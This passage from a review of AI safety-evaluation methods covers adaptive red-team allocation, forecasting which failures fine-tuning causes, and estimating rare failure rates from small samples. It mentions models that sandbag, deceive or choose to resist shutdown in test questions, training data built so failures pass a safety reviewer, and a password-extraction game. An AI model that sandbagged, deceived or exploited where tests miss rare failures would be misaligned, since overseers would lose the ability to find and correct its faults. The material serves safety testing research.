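Stopping at the first successful attack also distorts the feedback. Suppose attacks A and B both succeed on the same 50 of 100 requests, and A always runs first. B then runs only on the 50 requests where A failed, so its record is 0 successes in 50 attempts, although it would have worked on half of all the requests. This does no harm while A works, because running B after it adds nothing. But if a new filter blocks A and not B, B will wrongly appear useless. Russo and colleagues describe a similar method for search results, where a user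 stops at the first attractive link, but they assume that each link's appeal is independent of the others'.

The tester could reduce this distortion by running the whole library on a small random sample of requests. Ten requests would take 300 attempts. The results would show how many attacks work on the same request and give a less distorted ranking to start from after a change.

### Other ways of spreading the attempts

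*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) spread attempts over ten prompt styles. It compared a rule that usually repeats the most successful style with one that favours styles tried less often. On GPT-4o, the more exploratory rule succeeded on fewer requests at the first attempt (30% against 37%) but on more within ten attempts (93% against 86%). On GPT-4o-mini, it was slightly behind on both measures. The study counted any response without certain refusal phrases as a success, so the rates may be too high. Exploration is more likely to help when the tester has enough attempts left to use what she learns.

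In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) applied Thompson sampling to 70 customer-service scenarios for an airline agent, using 824 recorded trials. They ranked scenarios by risk, multiplying each random draw by a harm score from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an action that cannot be undone. With 50 trials, their best policy found 86% of the harm-weighted failures that a tester with perfect knowledge would have found, compared with 25% for running the scenarios equally often. A simpler rule, which usually picked the scenario with the highest harm score times observed failure rate, reached 82%.

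The remaining gain came from features known before any trial, such as whether a scenario involves a payment. These features helped with budgets of 50 and 100 trials but made no clear difference from 150 onwards. In the scheduling experiment, judgements made before testing were also most useful when the tester had few results to go on.

However, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's problem was easier than most safety testing. When they ran the scenarios equally often, about 43% of trials failed, and a failure meant getting the task wrong, which isn't necessarily unsafe. Their score also counts every repeated failure, so a policy does well by rerunning scenarios that have already failed. The best policy found about 44 failures in its 50 trials. Since some scenarios had up to 17 recorded trials, those failures could have come from only three scenarios.

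## Forecasting which failures fine-tuning will cause

A developer may want to know how a model will fail before training it. Developers often make new models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and this can have surprising side effects. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained to write insecure code also began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

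In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a forecaster can predict from the training data which failures fine-tuning will cause. Given a model, a dataset and a failure mode (such as deception or flattery), the forecaster estimates the probability that training will increase that failure. Their main aim was to help developers clean up training data, but a tester could also use the forecasts to decide which failure modes to examine first in a new model.

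### The benchmark

The benchmark has over 5,000 questions built from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. One question might be whether training GPT-4.1 on flattering business advice would make it more deceptive. Covering every combination would take 8,704 questions, but each pairing of a model and a dataset needs its own training run, so Chen and colleagues ran only some of the pairings.

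Ten of the datasets each teach one failure in one subject. In one, a tutor pads essays to satisfy a grading rubric, and in another, a coding assistant deliberately gives weak help, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-4o wrote these responses, and GPT-5 kept those that contained a real failure but would probably get past a safety reviewer. Six datasets contain only questions with accurate answers. The other 16 come from two public collections of training conversations, Dolci and UltraChat, and bad examples make up between 0% and 50% of each.

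Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions with four possible replies to a user, exactly one of which shows the failure. In a question about flattery, for example, a user wants to put all his savings into risky investments, and the failing reply praises his instinct. The model answers each question 20 times, and its failure rate is the share of answers that pick the failing reply. Chen and colleagues measured this rate before and after training.

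### What counts as an increase

An increase has to meet two conditions. The first is a statistical test that compares the rates before and after training question by question (a one-sided paired Wilcoxon test, with p below 0.05). With 200 questions, this test can detect an average rise of half a percentage point, which is too small to matter. The second condition is therefore that the rise must be larger than harmless training would cause in the same model:

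threshold = μ + K × σ

Here μ is the average change in that failure rate after training on each of the six accurate datasets, and σ is the standard deviation of those changes. K is set separately for each model so that, on average, no more than 5% of harmless training runs cross the threshold.

Suppose harmless training raises a model's flattery rate by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 3. The threshold is then 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.3 points. A rise from 3% to 4% would be too small to count, but a rise to 5% would count if it also passed the statistical test.

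Excluding the accurate datasets, 15% of the counted increases were still below one percentage point. These small increases don't account for the main result, because the best forecaster's AUROC rose from 0.801 to 0.832 when Chen and colleagues dropped all increases below two percentage points.

### Stronger models and unseen data

Chen and colleagues fitted their forecaster to results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using nine datasets left out of the fitting. This imitates the situation of a developer who has results for older models and wants a forecast for a better one. The failure rate increased in 95 of the 426 test questions, a base rate of 22%.

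The test models were not very different from the training models, though. The weakest test model, Qwen3.5-9B, has an estimated score of 24 on the capability index that Chen and colleagues used, while the two best training models score 23. Four of the five test models also have smaller relatives in the training group. The new datasets that teach a failure came from the same GPT-4o and GPT-5 procedure as the old ones. Forecasts could be less accurate for a much more capable model or for data from another source.

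### Asking a model directly

In the simplest method, a language model reads the definition of the failure mode, ten sample questions, 100 training examples, the target model's earlier failure rates and the rule for counting an increase. It then states the probability of an increase. The 17 frontier models that Chen and colleagues tried had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, ahead of newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On a version of the test in which half the cases were increases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Seeing more of the dataset didn't help the two models tested this way.

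Asking target models to forecast the effects of their own training gave an AUROC of 0.448. This is below chance, but with only 95 increases, random guessing would land at least that far from 0.5 about one time in eight. The result gives no sign that the models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider lacks. It isn't strong evidence against privileged access either, because the target models were weaker than the outside forecasters and may just be worse at forecasting.

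Information about past outcomes helped much more. Chen and colleagues showed three frontier models how weaker models had changed after training on the same data, and the frontier models' AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model's results. A developer could therefore learn a lot from one trial run on a small model.

They also trained an open model, Inkling, on the answers to the earlier questions, which raised its AUROC from 0.553 to 0.682. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gain on a different task. GPT-4.1 predicted the outcomes of AI research ideas with 51.9% accuracy, and training on past results raised this to 77%. Training a model on its own written reasoning worked less well in both studies. It didn't help GPT-4.1, and it improved Inkling's Brier score from 0.190 to 0.177 but slightly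 lowered its AUROC, to 0.542. The comparison was unfair for Inkling, because the procedure for selecting good reasoning discarded most examples of increases.

### The decomposed forecaster

The most accurate method, the decomposed forecaster, combines four numbers:

- **Base rate:** how often this failure mode increased in the earlier training runs.
- **Coherence:** how consistently and deliberately the data pushes towards this failure. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns and how common they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the examples and gives a score from 0 to 100. The forecaster uses the average of five such scores.
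- **Breadth:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 failure modes. A dataset that teaches one failure strongly often increases others too, and this score had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that increased.
- **Earlier rate:** the target model's failure rate before training.

A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability, combines them. Each number is first expressed as standard deviations above or below its average. The fitted formula is:

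s = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × earlier rate

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If all four numbers are average, s is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation above average, s is −0.07 and the forecast is 48%. If the base rate is also one standard deviation above average, the forecast is 71%.

Coherence and breadth are so closely correlated (0.97) that the regression can give one too much weight and offset the excess with a negative weight on the other. The negative weight on coherence therefore doesn't mean that coherent bad data is safer. Refitting the formula without coherence gave about the same results.

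On the test questions, the decomposed forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. It was right on 69.7% of questions in the version with equal numbers of increases and non-increases. Chen and colleagues compare the Brier score with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. A fairer comparison is a constant forecast at the 22% base rate, which scores 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The decomposed forecaster's Brier score is about 23% lower.

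| Forecast | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 22% (arithmetic) | 0.5 | 0.173 |
| Inkling, before training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Base rate of the failure mode alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Chen and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.03 for the AUROC, but they treat the 426 questions as independent. The questions come from only 27 training runs on nine datasets, so the real uncertainty is larger. When they randomly split the models and datasets 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82.

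### Why four numbers beat one judgement

Much of the advantage comes from information that the directly prompted models didn't have. Some failure modes increase far more often than others, and this base rate alone gives an AUROC of 0.713, higher than any of the 17 models achieved when asked directly. Chen and colleagues also took a version of the formula with an AUROC of 0.797 and refitted it without some of its inputs. The AUROC fell to 0.655 without the base rate and to 0.736 without coherence and breadth, the two numbers that come from reading the data.

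Language models also seem more useful when they answer a narrower question. The coherence score alone gives an AUROC of 0.717. It was produced by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are older than several models that did worse when asked for a probability. Forecasting an increase takes more than describing bad patterns in a dataset, because it also requires guessing how training will change a particular model and whether the change will cross a threshold. GPT-5 could also search the full dataset, so the narrower question may not fully explain the better result.

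Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an AUROC of 0.785, too close to the formula's 0.801 for the difference to mean much. The formula therefore adds little to the ranking once a model has the information. But its probabilities are far more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol's, whose Brier score of 0.206 is worse than that of the constant forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol knew the rule for counting an increase but not the numerical thresholds, whereas the regression learned from outcomes that already reflected them. Adjusting GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities to match past outcomes might remove much of the gap, but Chen and colleagues don't report trying this.

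### Choosing a dataset and choosing what to test

A developer deciding whether a dataset is safe needs to compare datasets, while a tester who has just received a newly trained model needs to compare failure modes. Chen and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for these two uses and got very different results.

| Information used | All questions | Within one failure mode | Within one dataset |
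|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Base rate and earlier rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four numbers | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

Reading the fine-tuning data helps a developer compare datasets on one failure mode, raising the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.792. It doesn't help a tester rank failure modes within one dataset, where the AUROC is 0.841 with or without it. The tester would do just as well with a fixed list of failure modes, ordered mainly by how often each one increased in the past.

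The high correlation between coherence and breadth explains why. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a dataset a high score for one failure mode, it usually gave it high scores for the others too. The scores therefore show how harmful a dataset is in general, but not which failures it will cause.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and found that models with the same overall misalignment rate could show different kinds of misbehaviour. A forecaster that is better at reading training data might predict some of these differences.

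The forecaster also can't predict much about how models will differ, because its only input that depends on the target model is the rate of misbehavior before fine-tuning. That rate only weakly predicts behavior afterward. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that had misbehaved much less before fine-tuning still became misaligned after it.

### Multiple-choice answers and real conversations

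All of these results concern multiple-choice answers. Whether a model picks a deceptive reply from a list may not predict whether it deceives anyone in conversation. Chen and colleagues describe the questions as a proxy for open-ended behaviour, but they tested that behaviour only indirectly, by using the forecasts to clean a dataset and then auditing the model trained on it.

The experiment began with 1,000 UltraChat conversations. The forecaster predicted which failure modes the data would increase, and a language model deleted examples that showed them. These steps were repeated until no forecast was above its normal level, by which point the language model had deleted 244 examples. On the multiple-choice questions, the cleaned data increased failures less than the original data for all four models tested, but the improvement was more than half a percentage point for only one. For GPT-4.1,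 deleting 244 examples at random worked better than this targeted deletion.

For the open-ended audits, Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one language model holds long conversations with another. GPT-5.5 held 1,500 conversations with each version of GPT-4.1 and rated, from 1 to 10, how concerning that version's behaviour was. The average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the original data and 2.91 after training on the cleaned data. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance. In shorter conversations, the cleaned version did slightly worse.

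The original data had hardly made GPT-4.1 worse, which left little for the cleaning to fix, so these audits don't show that the forecasts were wrong. Auditing models trained on the clearly harmful datasets would be more informative, because it could show whether the failures that increased in conversation were the ones the forecaster had predicted.

Hunter and colleagues come closer to such a check because they measured free-text answers. They trained three models towards each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and had a language model score how every other trait changed. They compared several forecasts with the measured changes.

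| Forecast | Correlation with measured changes |
|---|---|
| The target model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | 0.35 |
| Average change in the trait after the model's other training runs | 0.58 |
| Changes in other models after the same training | 0.71 |

Here too, past outcomes predicted the effects of training better than a language model's judgement did, and self-forecasts did worst. The average change resembles Chen and colleagues' base rate, since both describe what tends to change regardless of the training data. Hunter and colleagues did not test a learned combination like the decomposed forecaster, so their results don't show whether its advantage would hold for free text.

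Some of the changes would have been hard to guess. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. A tester who tested only for failures that resembled the training data would probably have missed this. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning.

### Other training methods and hidden signals

A forecast also depends on how the developer trains the model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned, and stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment. Chen and colleagues used a single training recipe for each model, so their forecasts might be too high for a developer who trains more gently.

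Some harmful data also looks innocent. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used datasets that shifted a model's preferences without mentioning the subject. GPT-4o read the data and detected none of these effects. To predict the shifts, Wang and colleagues instead averaged the model's internal activity while it processed the training data, then added this average to its activity while it answered test questions. For a dataset that raised the model's preference for pandas from 13.4% to 30.0%, the method predicted 25.8%. It was much less accurate in other cases, predicting 22.0% for a preference for Ronald Reagan that reached 98.4%, and a rise to 83.0% for New York City when the preference fell from 75.8% to 3.4%. Wang and colleagues also chose the adjustment strength that gave the best result, so these weren't true advance forecasts. The method requires access to the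 model's internals.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They identified features that were more common in the preferred responses and predicted that training would strengthen them. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. They also correctly predicted that the model would become less safe, because some of the preferred responses complied with unsafe requests. But they measured the feature changes on prompts from the training dataset, where changes are easier to predict than behaviour in new situations.

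### From forecasts to a test plan

Nobody in these studies used forecasts to divide up red-teaming work, but we can roughly estimate the possible gain from the AUROCs. Suppose training makes 22% of failure modes more common, and a tester can examine only 4 of the 16. Assume also that the scores of the failure modes that increase and those that don't follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.841, she would catch about 63% of the increases, compared with 25% if she chose at random and about 60% if she ranked the failure modes by base rate alone.

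But these base rates may not suit her model. They come from 20 small datasets, most with planted failures, while a commercial model goes through several stages of training on much larger datasets. She would need base rates from models trained in a similar way. She would also need the training data to use the part of the forecaster that reads it, and developers seldom share that data with outside testers.

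To order the tests by risk, she would also need the expected rate of each failure after training, multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability of an increase doesn't measure either one. If a model invents sources in 20% of answers both before and after training, the rate hasn't increased, but the failure still deserves testing. If its rate of sabotaging code rises from 0.1% to 1%, that counts as an increase, but the failure remains rare.

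A direct trial would train several models on new datasets and finalize the forecasts before any testing. Three teams would then each run the same number of open-ended audits on each model. One team would divide its audits among the failure modes according to the full forecast, another according to the base rates alone, and the third equally. The trial would compare how many different failures each team found and how serious they were. The base-rate team is essential because the multiple-choice results suggest it would do as well as the team with the full forecast.

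*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) concludes that models' predictions can help researchers decide which experiments to run first but can't yet replace the experiments themselves. Testers should be similarly cautious about skipping failure modes with low forecasts. In the example above, more than a third of the increases would be among the 12 failure modes the tester didn't examine, so she should use some of her audits to test a random sample of those.

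## Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts before release, and users may then send it billions. A failure that occurs on one prompt in 100,000 will probably not appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small random sample of prompts to estimate how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. Language models wrote the prompts in the experiments, but the forecast comes from a straight line fitted to the test results.

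### Elicitation probability

The method needs more information about each prompt than whether it passed. Jones and colleagues use the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows a given behaviour, such as explaining how to make a chemical weapon. If the behaviour is a failure, this is the prompt's failure probability. Prompts with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.00001% will both almost certainly pass a single test, but the first is 10,000 times as likely to fail. These probabilities can therefore show how close the model came to failing, even in a sample with no failures.

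A tester can measure this probability by sampling many responses and counting the failures. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues instead wrote one harmful sentence for each topic and calculated the probability that the model would answer with exactly that sentence. This takes only one pass through the model, but it ignores every other way of giving the same information.

### Extending a straight line

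The first step is to convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending the line cannot produce a forecast above 100%.

Jones and colleagues then take the ten highest scores in the sample and fit a line that relates each score to the share of prompts scoring at least as high:

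log(share) = a × score + b

The highest score among n prompts should be close to the score that one prompt in n reaches. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

forecast score = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth-ranked prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the top prompt 0.1%. The line then has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4.

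| Share of prompts | log n | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 4.6 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 9.2 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 11.5 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 13.8 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

For 100,000 prompts, the forecast score is −(11.5 − 22.4) / (−8.0), or about −1.36, which converts back to a 2.1% failure rate for the worst prompt. This forecast is roughly 20 times the failure rate of the worst prompt in the sample.

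The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the line had passed through 0.2% instead of 0.1% for the top prompt, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 5.9%.

The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a set. For many kinds of data, higher values become rarer in a way that makes this plot nearly straight. Elicitation probabilities are not guaranteed to behave this way, so the main support for the method is how well it did in tests.

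### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probabilities in four Claude models, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with the results on larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores in the sample. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

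| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, such as 50% | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one response per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The chance of at least one failure across a set of prompts can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, sending each prompt once gives a 63% chance of at least one failure.

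When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even these errors averaged less than two percentage points. The line underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate could make a developer too confident.

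Another test varied the system prompt instead of the user's prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions under 100,000 system prompts, each describing an assistant for some field such as law or medicine. Each question had two possible answers, one of which was a misaligned action, such as resisting being shut down. The task was to forecast the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer under any of the system prompts. The average error was 0.05 with the line and 0.12 with the bell curve.

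This average includes questions on which a system prompt in the sample had already made the model favour the misaligned answer. On the other questions, where a forecast is most useful, the error was 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the bell curve. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one measure, the line did no better than the bell curve (0.07 against 0.06). The line's advantage is therefore smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

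A more realistic but smaller misuse test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. A response counted as harmful if it contained a keyword for the dangerous information. Forecasts for the worst prompt were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in the sample was the worst overall gave errors of about a factor of 3.

Such forecasts take many responses if the tester estimates the probabilities by sampling. Sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 responses, enough to run all 10,000 prompts in the larger set ten times each. The forecast saves work only when the larger set is far too big to test, or when the tester can calculate the probabilities without sampling.

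In every test, the sample and the larger set came from the same source, and the larger set was at most about 1,000 times as big. Real users may ask about things that no test prompt covered, and attackers change their prompts when a model refuses. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts under either condition.

### Dividing compute between two red-teaming models

A tester who uses a language model to write attack prompts can often choose between a small, cheap model and a larger one that writes better prompts but fewer for the same money. She can take a small sample from each, fit a line to each set of scores, and compare the forecasts at the number of prompts her budget would buy from each model.

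Suppose the larger model's prompts follow the line in the worked example, and the smaller model's prompts have a forecast worst case of 0.28% among 100,000. If the larger model costs ten times as much per prompt, the same budget buys 10,000 of its prompts, but it is still the better choice because their forecast worst case is 0.56%. If it costs 100 times as much, the budget buys 1,000 prompts with a forecast worst case of 0.1%, and the smaller model is better.

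Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the small model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the large one, in 223 settings that varied the sample size, the budget and the price difference. The forecast picked the model with the higher actual worst case in 63% of the settings. Always picking the model that more often had the higher worst case would have been right in 54%.

Many of the wrong choices mattered little because the two models did about equally well. Where their worst cases differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast chose correctly 79% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a public summary of the study, gives only this higher figure. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same simple rule would have been right in those settings. The settings also reuse the same prompts, so 223 of them provide less evidence than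 223 independent trials would.

The forecasts in this experiment tended to be too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated. This probably favours the small model, because its forecast has to extrapolate to more prompts. The comparison also considers only the worst prompt from each model. A tester who wants many different failures might prefer a model whose prompts are more varied, even if its worst prompt is slightly weaker.

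### When the sample misses a kind of failure

A line fitted to ordinary prompts gives no information about a rare kind of prompt that works differently. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (earlier titled *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*), Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a type that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred.

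Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into parts with different causes. One part comes from chance and usually makes the forecast too high, which is safer than underestimating the risk. The method treats the top score in a sample of 1,000 as a one-in-1,000 score, but its rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is closer to one in 1,800. The line therefore rises too steeply.

Another part of the forecast's error comes from the shape of the scores, which may curve above or below the fitted line. Leaving a kind of prompt out of the sample adds a further error, which always makes the forecast too low.

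Underestimates also occur with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

A larger sample helps, but it may have to be much larger. If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up 0.32% of the total, the tester needs about 935 random prompts for a 95% chance of including even one. She would need over 3,000 to expect ten, the number of scores used to fit the line.

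If she already knows about this kind of prompt, she can collect examples separately and fit a line to them alone. Otherwise, she has to search for them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that methods that rely on finding failing inputs will probably give an estimate of zero when the search finds none. They propose extrapolating from the model's internal activity instead, which requires access to its internals.

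### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model so that the line fits it better. They fine-tune it by repeating these steps:

1. Split a large set of prompts at random into a small sample and a large set that stands in for real use.
2. Fit the line to the highest scores in the small sample and extend it.
3. Measure how far the line misses the highest scores in the large set.
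4. Adjust the model to reduce those misses.

The quantity they reduce is the forecastability loss:

loss = sum of weight × (forecast score − actual score)²

The sum covers the highest scores in the large set, which are too rare for the small sample to represent. The weights make each tenfold increase in the number of prompts count equally.

A model can also reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous, for example by starting to fail on common prompts as often as on the rare ones. In one trial without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block the part of any adjustment that would directly raise a score.

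Two small experiments tested the method. In a password game, the system prompt for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters contains a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. User prompts try to extract the password, and a few contain attacks optimised against that model. In a gridworld, a simulated agent has to reach a goal on a small map, and a few of the maps contain many traps. The agent's score is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. In both experiments, the small sample usually included none of the rare prompts or maps, but the large set almost always included some.

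| | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample and large set | 44 and 891 prompts | 96 and 1,920 maps |
| Share of the rare kind | 0.32% | 0.15% |
| Reduction in squared error, forecastability training | about 60 times | 14 times |
| Reduction, ordinary training to lower risk | under 6 times | 15 times |
| Reduction, correcting the forecast only | under 6 times | 6 times |
| Reduction, forecastability training plus correction | about 75 times | 52 times |
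| Reduction, ordinary training plus correction | under 6 times | 26 times |

The correction adjusts the forecast with a simple formula fitted on the training sets. All the results are for passwords and maps kept out of training.

The 60-fold reduction in squared error in the password experiment means that the typical error fell by a factor of only about 8. Both kinds of training also made the highest probability of revealing the password about 40 orders of magnitude smaller, and a developer hardly needs an accurate forecast of a risk that small. In the gridworld, forecastability training had no advantage over ordinary training until Schwarzer and Niekum added the correction.

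A gentler version of the training, which changes the model as little as possible, is a better test of whether forecasts can improve while some risk remains. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, so the typical error fell by about half. Forecasts improved for 33 of the 40 sets of WildChat prompts kept out of training.

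This doesn't solve the problem of unknown failures, because the developer needs large training sets that already contain the rare kinds of failure, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the models only on new examples of the same kinds. An outside tester also usually can't retrain the model. Training against a risk score can make that score misleading, for example if the model learns to reveal the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model revealed the password in 388, and the trained model in none.

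### Estimating one prompt's failure probability

All these forecasts start from the failure probabilities of individual prompts, which require many samples to measure when failures are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses from each of five small models to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

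As in Broadwater and Broadwater's deep runs, some of these failures may be false alarms by the judge. Olmo's much lower result suggests that false alarms were rare, at least on its responses.

To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sampled responses from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then corrected for the alteration. Each harmful response gets a weight, the probability that the original model would produce it divided by the probability that the altered copy would. With k responses, the estimate is:

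failure probability ≈ (sum of the weights of the harmful responses) / k

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 responses and the altered copy once in five. A sample of 500 responses from the original has a 95% chance of containing no failures, so it usually gives an estimate of zero. A sample of 500 from the copy contains about 100 failures. If the copy is 2,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of these failures, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is then 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 0.01%, which matches the original model's failure rate.

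In practice, the weights differ, and a few large ones can dominate the total. If the copy fails in ways that the original almost never does, most of the harmful responses have tiny weights and add little information. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for a copy that failed often but stayed close to the original. Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses. They report estimating probabilities of around 0.01% with 500 samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where these were rare.

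The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. If a failure has a probability of 0.01%, 10,000 ordinary responses contain one on average, and observing one failure is consistent with a true probability from about 0.0003% to 0.06%. The comparison therefore can't show that the new estimates are accurate for failures this rare.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can use it only on open models. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test.

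### Using the estimates to choose tests

The straight-line forecast can help a tester decide whether to keep looking for worse prompts, but it doesn't identify the worst one, which is usually a prompt she hasn't run or even written. In the worked example, going from 100,000 prompts to a million would raise the forecast worst case from 2.1% to 5.4%. If the line for another kind of failure rises faster, or that failure would do more harm, she could spend her testing budget on it instead. She should still reserve some of the budget for new sources of prompts, because a low forecast applies only to the kinds of prompt in her sample.

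Importance sampling can help a tester choose which prompts to test first, because it can rank prompts that have never failed. Angell and colleagues used another language model to reword 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw harmful answers. Rewording often changed the estimated failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Qwen 2.5 7B's estimated probability was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. When they sampled ordinary responses to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared after fewer attempts.

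However, ranking 1,000 prompts this way takes half a million responses, at 500 per prompt. A tester could first rank the prompts with a method that takes less computation, such as similarity to earlier failures, and run the full estimate only on the prompts at the top. The large effect of rewording also suggests including several wordings of each request, even if that means covering fewer requests.

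A tester can save more responses by combining the methods. Because the line uses only the ten highest scores, Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling a prompt once it looks unlikely to have one of those scores. This would concentrate sampling on the riskiest prompts in the sample and improve the forecast, but they have not tested the idea.

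## Estimating the overall failure rate when tests were chosen for risk

Suppose a tester has a pool of 10,000 prompts. A predictor rates 1,000 of them as high-risk and 9,000 as low-risk. The high-risk prompts fail 20% of the time and the low-risk ones 1%, so running every prompt once would produce about 200 + 90 = 290 failures, a rate of 2.9%. The tester doesn't know these rates, and she can run only 500 tests. She wants to find failures, so she draws 400 prompts at random from the high-risk group and 100 from the low-risk group.

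She finds about 81 failures in 500 tests, a rate of 16.2%, which is more than five times the true rate. The figure is too high because high-risk prompts make up 80% of her tests but only 10% of the pool.

### Weighting each result

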